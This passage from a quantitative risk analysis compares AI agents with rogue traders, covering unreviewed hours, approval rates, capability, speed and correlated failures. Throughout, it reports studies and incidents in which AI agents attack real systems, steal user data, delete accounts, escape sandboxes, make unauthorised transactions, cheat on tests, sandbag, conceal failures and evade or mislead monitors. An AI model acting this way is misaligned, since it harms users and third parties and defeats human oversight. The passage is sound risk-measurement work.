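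Fortin (2026), *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, reports a similar pattern among Anthropic's own staff. By August, their agents were working six hours for every hour a person worked. The agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for someone to answer. An analyst who used the full length of these sessions would count five times as many hours as the agents were active. An agent-year includes this waiting time, so analysts have to subtract it before counting unreviewed hours.

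These figures still leave out some of the least supervised work. Both the OpenAI study and Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions exclude agents that run from automated scripts with no user present. The runs in Anthropic's four security incidents lasted 10 hours or more, far longer than almost any turn in the interactive data.

Approvals can also mean less than they appear to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness, but users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval and only 3% of individual requests. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by what reviewers actually do, so a T2 agent counts as T3 if the logs show that people approve everything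 by reflex. They suggest planting harmless errors among the proposed actions to measure how many reviewers catch.

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. This change greatly increases the number of unreviewed actions if only human review counts, but may reduce it if software review counts too. Banks also use software to match trades, so an analyst who counts automatic checks as review for traders should do the same for agents.

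Companies do not always move toward more autonomy. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports monthly surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share that allowed some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Part of the drop may reflect different respondents, but any estimate of unreviewed actions should still state its date.

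### Time unattended and METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a widely cited "time horizon" for each model. The figure is based on how long tasks take skilled people, and it does not measure how long an agent works unsupervised, although it can look as if it does. METR measures or estimates the human time for a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts success half the time.

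The time horizon is therefore measured in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how difficult a task is, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Jellyfish Research confuses human working time with agent running time when it predicts from METR's trend that agents will be able to run for four hours on a single task by the end of 2026.

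An agent's time horizon and the time it runs unsupervised can differ widely in either direction. An agent may finish a task that takes a human five hours in less than an hour. A simple program with a very short horizon can run unattended for a month if it only checks a mailbox every ten minutes. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, although an agent left alone with all of them would run unsupervised for a long time.

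Anthropic's February study contrasts METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes. It cautions that the two are not directly comparable, but still concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. The contrast only weakly supports that conclusion. A model working at seven times human speed would take 41 minutes to finish a task that takes a person 4 hours 49 minutes, and the gap would disappear for the longest turns. The horizon is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026).

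A longer horizon may still increase unsupervised time, because people give longer tasks to more capable models. But METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, since the remaining failures may be more complex and take people longer to fix. An analyst should measure unsupervised time from logs rather than infer it from the horizon.

### Sorting cases into groups

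Autonomy levels are still useful for deciding which agents to compare with which traders, since this only requires the levels to separate different situations. The analyst estimates a rate for each group and adds up the expected events, as with different kinds of opportunity.

Suppose a company runs payment agents for 1,000 agent-years. In 700 of them a person approves every payment, and in the other 300 nobody does. The traders behind the earlier estimate of 5.4 billion-dollar events per million trader-years could usually commit money without advance approval, so their rate fits only the 300 unsupervised agent-years. It gives 0.0016 expected events for those years, compared with 0.0054 if applied to the whole fleet. The 700 supervised agent-years need a separate rate, which cannot be estimated from the rogue-trader record. If half of those approvals are reflexive, 350 agent-years move to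 the unsupervised group, and its estimate rises to 0.0035.

Sorting traders into groups leaves less data for each group. With two cases at the twelve banks, most groups would contain none. A group with no cases in 100,000 trader-years has a 95% interval from zero to 37 events per million trader-years, so we could not conclude that its rate is below the 5.4 for all traders. Two or three broad groups are therefore more practical than five.

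### Why trusted agents can look safer

A difference in failure rates between groups of agents may not be the effect of autonomy, because people choose which agents to trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned". *Soei* (2026) applies the same idea in a scale for coding agents, which gain a level when their test results meet a target and lose it when the results get worse.

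Suppose a company has equal numbers of reliable and unreliable agents, and removing human approval doubles the failure rate of both kinds. The company removes approval for 90% of the reliable agents' hours and 10% of the unreliable agents' hours.

| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable agents | 1 failure in 10,000 hours | 18 failures in 90,000 hours |
| Unreliable agents | 90 failures in 90,000 hours | 20 failures in 10,000 hours |
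| All agents | 91 failures in 100,000 hours | 38 failures in 100,000 hours |

The agents without approval fail 58% less often overall, even though lack of approval doubles every agent's failure rate. If a company relied on the bottom row and removed approval from the remaining agents, failures would rise.

The user's skill can have the same effect. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice, and experts' sessions were more likely to succeed. Taking more actions per instruction was therefore associated with better results, but a novice would not gain an expert's judgement by letting the agent do more.

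Anthropic's comparison of approval methods has a similar weakness. Among Claude Code sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in skill and in the tasks they attempted. The denominator also includes only flagged sessions. If the systems flagged sessions with the automatic check three times as often as those with manual approval, the automatic check would have the higher rate of serious harm overall. Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment, which avoids this problem.

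The rogue trader Kerviel's fraud inflated his declared earnings, so a bank that gave traders more freedom based on those earnings would have rewarded the fraud. An AI agent that hides its failures could similarly pass a reliability test, and the group with the most autonomy would then contain both the best agents and those most skilled at hiding their failures.

The surest way to avoid self-selection is to assign autonomy at random among agents that do similar work. If a company won't do this, a change of default can help. When Anthropic switched new sessions to the automatic check in August, many users moved without choosing to, while large business customers at first kept the old default. Comparing how failure rates changed in the two groups would remove much of the effect of self-selection. This could work for common failures such as deleted files, but billion-dollar losses are too rare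 for any such comparison to detect a difference.

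## Adjusting for speed and capability

AI agents work faster than traders, and the most advanced ones can do things that few traders could, such as break into a computer system. Both differences seem to call for an adjustment factor. But such factors are easy to invent, and a few of them together can matter more than the data. Three factors that could each lie anywhere from 1 to 10 have a product anywhere from 1 to 1,000. A factor belongs in the estimate only if it passes four tests:

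1. Someone can measure the underlying quantity for both traders and agents.
2. The denominator does not already contain it.
3. We know whether it raises or lowers the estimate.
4. The analyst gives a range for it, not only a single value.

The earlier adjustment for working hours passes all four tests. The hours can be found in payroll records and logs, and a rate per trader-year does not account for the difference in hours. Longer hours can only raise the risk, and the adjustment factor is between 1 and 4.4.

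### More actions per hour

Adjusting for speed is harder than adjusting for hours. The invented trader from the first section makes 25,000 decisions in about 2,000 working hours, or 12.5 an hour. The invented agent makes 2.5 million in 8,760 hours, or about 285 an hour, which is 23 times as many. Multiplying this speed ratio by the hours ratio of 4.4 gives 100, which is the full ratio between the per-decision and per-year estimates. Fully adjusting a yearly rate for hours and speed is therefore the same as switching to a rate per decision.

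An analyst who starts from the rate per decision and then multiplies by 100 because agents are faster counts speed twice. For the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 agents, this mistake would raise the forecast from 10 events a year to 1,000. Other denominators also include speed, but less obviously.

| Denominator | Does it already contain speed? |
|---|---|
| Agent-years of running time | No |
| Hours without review | No |
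| Delegated capital | No |
| Years of human-equivalent output | Yes, because a faster agent produces more per hour |
| Decisions, tool calls or unreviewed actions | Yes, because a faster agent takes more of them |
| Opportunities | Yes if the analyst counts occasions, no if the analyst counts agents that have the opportunity |

For a denominator that does not account for speed, the adjustment factor depends on whether risk comes from the number of actions or from elapsed time. The factor is the full ratio of 23 if every action is a new chance to go wrong, and 1 if the risk comes from elapsed time, as when a position loses money overnight. The full ratio is probably too high because most actions in a rogue trading scheme carry out a choice the trader has already made, but the data are not enough to narrow the range from 1 to 23.

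Speeds measured from logs can replace the invented ones, at least for agents. Anthropic counted 2,074 actions in one run from its security incidents. Each incident involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the agent took between 61 and 207 actions an hour. Banks could calculate the human rate from their records of traders' orders, but nobody appears to have published it. A comparison with that rate would have to count only an agent's orders, since most of its actions just gather information.

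### Speed and the time it takes to respond

Speed also affects severity, because a fast agent can do more damage before anyone stops it:

loss before stopping = loss per action × actions per hour × response time

Response time here runs from the first harmful action until the agent can do no more damage. It includes the time to notice the problem, decide what to do and cut off access. The table assumes that each harmful action causes a $100 loss.

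| | 10 actions an hour | 1,000 actions an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A person stops the activity after one hour | 10 actions, $1,000 | 1,000 actions, $100,000 |
| Software stops it after 36 seconds | 0.1 actions, $10 | 10 actions, $1,000 |

If both are stopped after an hour, the fast agent loses a hundred times as much as the slow trader. An automatic stop after 36 seconds, a hundredth of an hour, cuts the agent's loss to $1,000, the same as the trader loses when a supervisor takes an hour to step in. If the trader had the same automatic stop, the agent would again lose a hundred times as much, but both losses would be small.

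The analyst should measure speed against the overseer's response time. Multiplying actions per hour by response time gives the number of harmful actions that happen before the agent or trader is stopped. The severity factor is this number for the agent divided by the same number for the trader. If an agent acts 23 times as fast as the trader and its company catches it 23 times as soon, severity needs no adjustment for speed. The analyst can use this factor alongside a frequency per decision without double counting, provided that each episode is counted once, when it begins.

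An hour can be far too slow a response to an automated system. Well before AI agents, in 2012, faulty trading software at the American broker Knight Capital lost over $400 million in about 45 minutes. In Anthropic's run of 2,074 actions, the model found a real company's system at action 1,816, had downloaded all its users' email addresses by action 1,861 and deleted a user's account at about action 1,911. If the model worked at a steady pace, it finished the download 13 to 44 minutes after finding the system and deleted the account after 28 to 93 minutes. Someone who needed an hour to respond would have been too late to prevent the download and perhaps the deletion.

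The formula does not fit every kind of harm. One of the models in these incidents uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. PyPI removed it in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. The damage grew with the response time rather than the agent's speed, because other people's computers were installing the package. A single payment can empty an account before anyone can respond, so only a check before the payment would help. The money and systems within the agent's reach also cap the loss, even if the formula gives a higher figure.

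An automatic stop works only if something triggers it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 15 academic designs for trading agents built on language models. None of the papers describes a halt that works without consulting the model. Seven designs came with code, none of which enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. In a simulated market with 400 such agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started, so its response time was effectively infinite. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model prevented the crash.

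A check on each action removes speed from the calculation, because a faster agent also faces more checks. Anthropic tested the automatic check in Claude Code on the actions from three of its incidents. The check would have blocked 66% of the actions by Claude Mythos 5, 55% of those by Claude Opus 4.7 and 7% of those by an internal research model. If blocks were independent, then on average about 0.5 actions by Mythos 5, 0.8 by Opus 4.7 and 13 by the research model would get through before the first block.

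An agent can continue after being blocked once, and Mythos 5 often tried a similar action again. Claude Code asks the user what to do after three blocks in a row. Assuming independence as before, reaching three in a row would take about seven actions for Mythos 5 but over 3,000 for the research model, which is longer than any run whose length Anthropic has published. The response-time factor can pass all four tests only if the company measures its response time, for example by staging a false alarm, rather than relying on the delay designed into its software.

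### A constant failure rate for each minute of work

An agent that does a day's human work in an hour could count as one hour of exposure or as eight. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a failure rate in the second unit, the time a person would need for the work. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of this human time, however far it has got. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

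success rate = 0.5^(task length ÷ half-life)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This could happen if a long task were a chain of smaller ones and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task.

The evidence came from METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software. Ord's curve fitted them about as well as METR's own, although it has one parameter to METR's two. It predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives ratios between a sixth and a quarter for the models METR tested, all below the predicted 0.32.

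People did not follow the pattern either. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours. At a constant failure rate, their success would fall to about 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, but it was over 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that mixing people of different ability may have distorted the curve.

Hamilton (2026) tested the proposal with a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task:

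success rate = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*)

Here *t* is the task length and *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if *κ* is 1, falls during the task if *κ* is below 1, and rises if *κ* is above 1. Hamilton estimated *κ* at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate probably falls.

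*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this conclusion does not follow from the curve. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a failure rate of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a rate of 1 per hour, and neither rate changes. The curve for all tasks together starts with a failure rate of 0.55 per hour, but by three hours the rate has dropped to 0.16. This apparent improvement comes from the mix of tasks, because nearly all the successes at that length are on easy ones.

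Zhao used repeated runs to separate these explanations. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task. The matching single task is shorter than two hours if the rate rises during a task and longer if it falls. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For all five leading models in the older of two data releases, runs started at different times pointed to a rising rate. The newer release gave the same result for three of the five leading models that allowed this comparison. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models in that release showed a clear rise.

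The apparent rise may occur because the agent's errors compound as it works, or because longer tasks are harder for agents than the time humans take would suggest. Zhao points out that only tests of the same task at several lengths could distinguish these explanations. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports an accelerating failure rate and found that performance can collapse within as few as 16 self-directed steps. The direction of the effect remains in dispute, so a factor based on it fails the third test.

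A more basic objection is that an agent can fail a task without exceeding its authority, or appear to succeed by cheating. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mentions over 100 solutions in its evaluations that METR judged to be cheating. The proposal also fails the first test, because METR's human baseline does not describe traders.

Task failure may still say something about temptation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. This resembles the trader who hides a loss. We can write the connection as:

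unauthorised actions = occasions when the agent is failing × share of those occasions on which it breaks a rule

A failure rate could help estimate how often agents fail, but the share of failures in which they break rules has to come from tests of what agents do when they are failing. Some agents also break rules when nothing has gone wrong, and this formula leaves those cases out.

### Three effects of greater capability

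A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes, so it should have less to hide. As a rough illustration, Ord's formula implies that an agent with a half-life of eight hours would fail about 293 of 1,000 four-hour tasks, and that doubling the half-life would reduce this to 159. If the agent conceals 1% of its failures, concealments fall from about three to fewer than two. But this reduction disappears if the company responds to the better agent by assigning 1,000 eight-hour tasks instead, because failures return to 293.

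Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally set a model an impossible task in a cybersecurity test. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems, and this set off a security alert. A more capable model might recognise sooner that the task is impossible and say so, or it might succeed in getting into those systems.

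More capable agents could also be better at concealment. That would lower the number of cases a company detects, raise the loss in each one and perhaps encourage more schemes. In the earlier formula for detection time, cutting the chance that a daily check catches a scheme from 20% to 10% raises the average time to detection from 4.5 to 9.5 days. The loss roughly doubles if it grows steadily.

Evidence on concealment is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its written reasoning better and includes less incriminating material. It could also deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, but mostly when OpenAI told it to evade the monitors.

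METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. In only five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely, and no agent effectively erased the logs. METR also found that agents were weaker at stealth than at engineering. The sample includes only incidents that came to light, so it is biased towards poor concealment.

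A model can mislead a monitor unintentionally. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed it only the actions, their results and the user's messages.

Greater capability fairly clearly increases the possible loss, though the direction of its other effects is less clear. An agent that can find unknown security flaws may reach accounts it has no password for, so its credentials no longer limit the damage. OpenAI rates Astra as its first model with this level of hacking ability. AISI warns that the harm from cheating may grow with capability even if its frequency does not change. The size of the increase depends on the deployment, because a prepaid account without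 credit still limits the loss from a purchasing agent that cannot or does not break into anything else.

Frequency and severity need separate capability factors, because a single factor would hide cases where greater capability lowers one and raises the other. If greater capability halved the frequency of incidents and tripled their severity, the expected loss would rise by half, but a company that looked only at its incident count would see an improvement. Neither factor has been measured in human traders, because banks do not publish how rogue trading varies with skill. Kerviel's knowledge of his bank's controls suggests that expertise helps traders conceal rogue trading, but one case is not enough to estimate either factor.

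### How harmful behaviour changes between models

If capability had a steady effect on frequency, it should appear in tests of successive models. In Anthropic's simulated replication of its Mythos 5 incident, the rate of severely harmful action fell from about 80% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but the pattern across all eight models is less consistent. The table also gives Anthropic's results for ordinary coding and data tasks that an agent could not complete without testing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs.

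| Claude model | Severely harmful action in hacking test | Attempt to escape sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 is an outlier in the hacking test. Both newer models did much better than Mythos 5 but worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the results do not show a steady decline. In the sandbox test, rates mostly fall. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 in the hacking test but better in the sandbox test. With 150 hacking runs per model, the difference between 31% and 33% could easily be chance.

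Anthropic doubts that the tests can rank the models precisely. The results depend on how Anthropic built the automated auditor that tried to provoke harmful actions. The replication shows that a large improvement over one bad model is possible, but it does not measure how often models cause harm in real work or establish a trend that could be extended to the next model.

Training may explain more of the variation than capability does. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot complete a task. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a wider range of such exercises to a copy of Mythos 5 taken from midway through training. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 for how readily a model misread evidence to justify carrying on, the copy averaged 2.8 and the released model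 4.1. The copy and the released model shared a starting point, so this is better evidence for the effect of training than a comparison between separate models.

General safety tests did not predict the outlier. Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, yet Mythos 5's harmful-action rate in the later replication was twice as high as Opus 4.8's. Mythos 5.1 did well in the sandbox test, but in a broader automated audit Anthropic found its overall behaviour slightly worse than an Opus model's.

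OpenAI's figures for Sol and Astra also depend heavily on the test. The results below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra ÷ Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a forbidden target during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% | 0 |
| Making an unauthorised transaction, no confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% | 0.18 |
| Making an unauthorised transaction, with confirmation policy | 7.4% | 4.3% | 0.58 |
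| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% | 0.47 |

The transaction tests are the closest to rogue trading. The confirmation policy is a written instruction telling the agent when to ask for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. For Sol, it reduced unauthorised transactions about fivefold, almost as much as replacing Sol with Astra did. A company that already uses such a policy should expect a smaller improvement from switching to Astra, from 7.4% to 4.3%. Applying the 0.18 ratio measured without the policy would count the policy's benefit twice. OpenAI designed these tasks to be difficult, so even the lower rates do not describe normal use.

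The work in the last row is more ordinary. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff, had each model continue them from the same point and used a monitor to flag serious misbehaviour. Sol received 73 flags and Astra 34. If the counts are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of Astra's flags to Sol's is about 0.3 to 0.7. This is the best-supported comparison in the table, though the monitor may miss more of Astra's misbehaviour because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

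Models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model did so, Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. In an outside test by Apollo Research, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Apollo considered this low rate weak evidence of Astra's real tendencies, partly because Astra so often showed awareness of being tested.

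A drop to zero on a specific test may not reflect a general change. Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate an earlier incident in which OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as saying he does not find such drops encouraging. The smaller improvement on the broader coding test supports this doubt. AISI also found that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated hacking tests when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The change in instructions reduced the attack rate about thirtyfold, a much larger effect than the twofold difference between models in coding work.

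Comparisons across developers show no consistent effect of capability either. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated a company founder who asks an agent to help hide a suspicious $35,000 payment. Four successive Claude Opus models, from 4.5 to 4.8, tampered with company records in 2, 8, 3 and 1 of 20 runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 17 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13. Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models, and the 95% intervals for the Opus models all overlap. The test also measures obedience to a dishonest user, whereas a rogue trader deceives the employer.

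*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to separating capability from training. It placed models partway through a harmful course of action and recorded whether they continued. A model's release date predicted its behaviour better than its size did. The small Claude 4.5 Haiku did not continue in about 92% of cases, compared with about 76% for the larger but older Claude 4.5 Sonnet, probably because Haiku's safety training was more recent. However, most models pointed out the earlier misconduct less than 10% of the time. This weakens McCallum's proposal to replace the agent with a fresh one at intervals, since the new agent may end a scheme without reporting it.

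*History Anchors* (2026) found an effect in the opposite direction. In 100 scenarios, it showed models a record of three harmful steps and asked them to choose the next action. Four leading models never chose an unsafe action. Adding one sentence that asked them to stay consistent with past behaviour raised that rate to between 91% and 98%. Among models from the same developer, the most capable changed the most, perhaps because they are better at following instructions, including bad ones.

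An analyst can use these tests to update the estimate for an agent when a company replaces its model, if the test resembles the agent's work. The tests can't be used to convert a trader's rate into an agent's, because no traders have taken them. Without that comparison, the analyst should leave the capability factor for frequency at 1 in the main estimate and show how the result changes if that is wrong. In Anthropic's hacking test, Mythos 5 took harmful actions at 2.1 times the rate of Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5.1 took them at 0.4 times the rate of Mythos 5. The analyst should therefore allow for a range of at least 0.4 to 2.1 for a single change of model.

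## Why copies of one model are not separate traders

Two traders at neighbouring desks differ in character, experience and money worries, so when one hides a loss, the other usually does not. Instances of one AI model share the same weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. If a situation leads one instance to hide a loss, it may lead every instance in that situation to do the same. The average number of events stays the same, but they may happen all at once, as with harmful outputs that come in bursts. Traders are not fully independent either, since a market crash can push many of them into losses together.

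### One event a year, on average

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of going rogue in a year. The expected number of events is 1,000 × 0.001, or one a year. If the agents are independent, the chance of at least one event is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. If they are perfectly dependent, no agent goes rogue in 99.9% of years, and all 1,000 go rogue at once in the other 0.1%.

The correlation *ρ* is 0 if agents go rogue independently and 1 if they always do so together. Most fleets would probably fall between these extremes. For an event this rare, *ρ* is roughly the chance that a second agent goes rogue in a year when a first one has. If *ρ* is 0.1, that chance is about 10%, compared with 0.1% for independent agents.

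Different patterns of events can have the same correlation, as two examples with a *ρ* of 0.1 show. Under occasional copying, all 1,000 agents behave identically in a random tenth of years and independently in the rest. Under a shared yearly risk, all agents have the same chance of going rogue in a given year, but that chance is close to zero in most years and high in a few. The figures for shared yearly risk use a beta distribution. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) also uses one, for repeated judgments by one model.

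| Pattern | *ρ* | Chance of at least one event in a year | Average number of events in a year that has any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 0 | 63% | 1.6 |
| Occasional copying | 0.1 | 57% | 1.8 |
| Shared yearly risk | 0.1 | 4% | 24 |
| Perfect dependence | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

All four rows average one event a year, so a company that knows only its average rate cannot tell which row describes its fleet.

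Experiments with harmless choices have produced the same effect. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had groups of nine agents choose between a server with room for six jobs and one with room for two. In some groups all the agents saw the same random number, and in others each agent saw a different one. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the larger server almost equally often in both conditions (160 and 158 times out of 216). But groups whose agents saw different numbers completed an average of 7.25 of the eight possible jobs, compared with 5.12 for groups whose agents saw the same number and tended to crowd onto one server.

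A shared label can have the same effect. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested groups of four agents that decided separately whether to take part in an activity, with a target of one third taking part. When all four saw the same identification code, the average participation rate hardly changed, but all four made the same choice in 91% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of Gemini 3.8 Flash groups. Independent choices would have produced unanimity in 19% and 22% of groups. Telling the agents to choose at random and independently lowered unanimity only to 61% and 69%.

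### What the effective number can and cannot do

A standard formula converts *n* correlated agents into a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effective number for yes-or-no outcomes. This is the number of independent outcomes whose average would vary as much as the average of the *n* correlated ones. With 1,000 agents and a *ρ* of 0.1, the effective number is 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about 10. The correlation raises the standard deviation of the yearly number of events from about 1 to about 10.

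The formula is useful for judging how precisely a fleet's record measures its rate. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) notes that the effective number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 10 here. A company that adds another 100,000 copies in the same year therefore learns almost nothing more about the average rate. It would learn more from additional years or from agents that face different situations.

The effective number cannot replace the number of agents in a forecast. Ten agents with a 0.1% chance each would give 0.01 expected events a year, but the expected number for the fleet of 1,000 is still one. Using the effective number also gives the wrong chance of at least one event, because ten independent agents would have a 1% chance, while the two patterns with a *ρ* of 0.1 have chances of 57% and 4%. *The Phases of Hierarchy* makes a similar point about majority votes, whose outcome depends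 on the form of the dependence as well as its strength.

A company can take less comfort from a clean record if its agents share a risk than if they fail independently. At the same average rate, the probability of a year without an event is 37% if the agents are independent but 96% under the shared yearly risk. The earlier figure of 1.6 million loss-free agent-years, needed to show that agents are no worse than bank staff, holds only if agents fail independently.

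### Measured correlations

Nobody appears to have measured how strongly going rogue is correlated between instances, but several studies have measured the correlation for ordinary mistakes. Zhang and Martinez had seven small and medium-sized models each judge the same answers ten times. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents up to 64 times on the same question. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared the errors of nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

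| Study | What it compared | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez | Judgments of the same answer by one model | 0.50–0.93 | Ten judgments are worth 1.1–1.8 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | Runs of one agent on the same question | 0.30–0.77 | Four runs are worth 1.2–2.1 |
| Kohli | Errors of nine different models | 0.39 | Nine models are worth 2.2 |

People answering the same questions were less alike. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. This is the closest available comparison between people and models, though it depends on the assumption that the annotators were interchangeable.

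Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's data, the correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models shared wrong answers more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question on its test chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

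These correlations probably overstate the dependence within a typical fleet, because every model in a test receives the same questions. Some questions are hard for every model, and that alone makes errors coincide. A thousand agents handling unrelated tasks may be close to independent until something affects them all, such as a market crash, a faulty update or a malicious message sent to every inbox. The risk of a mass failure depends on the correlation at that moment, which could well be as high as in the tests.

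Copies also behave quite differently from one another. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on four scientific tasks and found that about 54% of the variation in scores arose between repeated runs of the same set-up. Behaviour also depends on context. When Anthropic showed fresh instances of Claude Mythos 5 single results from its security incident, they were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the instance in the incident had been.

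Even the way software describes a situation to agents can determine whether they synchronize. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents move around a circle after reading where the others were. GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries but not when they read histograms, and Claude agents did the reverse when the pull towards the group was stronger. An analyst therefore cannot use one value of *ρ* for a model in every setting. A range from near 0 for unrelated work to about 0.9 for a shared task better reflects this variation.

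### Four runs against one target

The choice between counting incidents and counting runs, which arose with Anthropic's accidental internet access, matters because runs may not be independent. In four runs of the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which shared a name with the test's fictional target. An analyst who counts these as four failed runs rather than one attacked company must group them when calculating the uncertainty.

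One way to do this is to square the total number of runs and divide it by the sum of the squared group sizes. Anthropic's July count had one group of four runs and two single runs:

(4 + 1 + 1)² ÷ (4² + 1² + 1²) = 36 ÷ 18 = 2

The six runs are about as informative as two independent events. The three ways of counting give the following results with 141,006 runs as the denominator.

| Way of counting | Count | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
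|---|---|---|---|
| Each incident once | 3 | 1 in 47,002 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 |
| Each run, treated as independent | 6 | 1 in 23,501 | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000 |
| Each run, with the four kept together | 6, worth about 2 | 1 in 23,501 | 1 in 194,000 to 1 in 6,500 |

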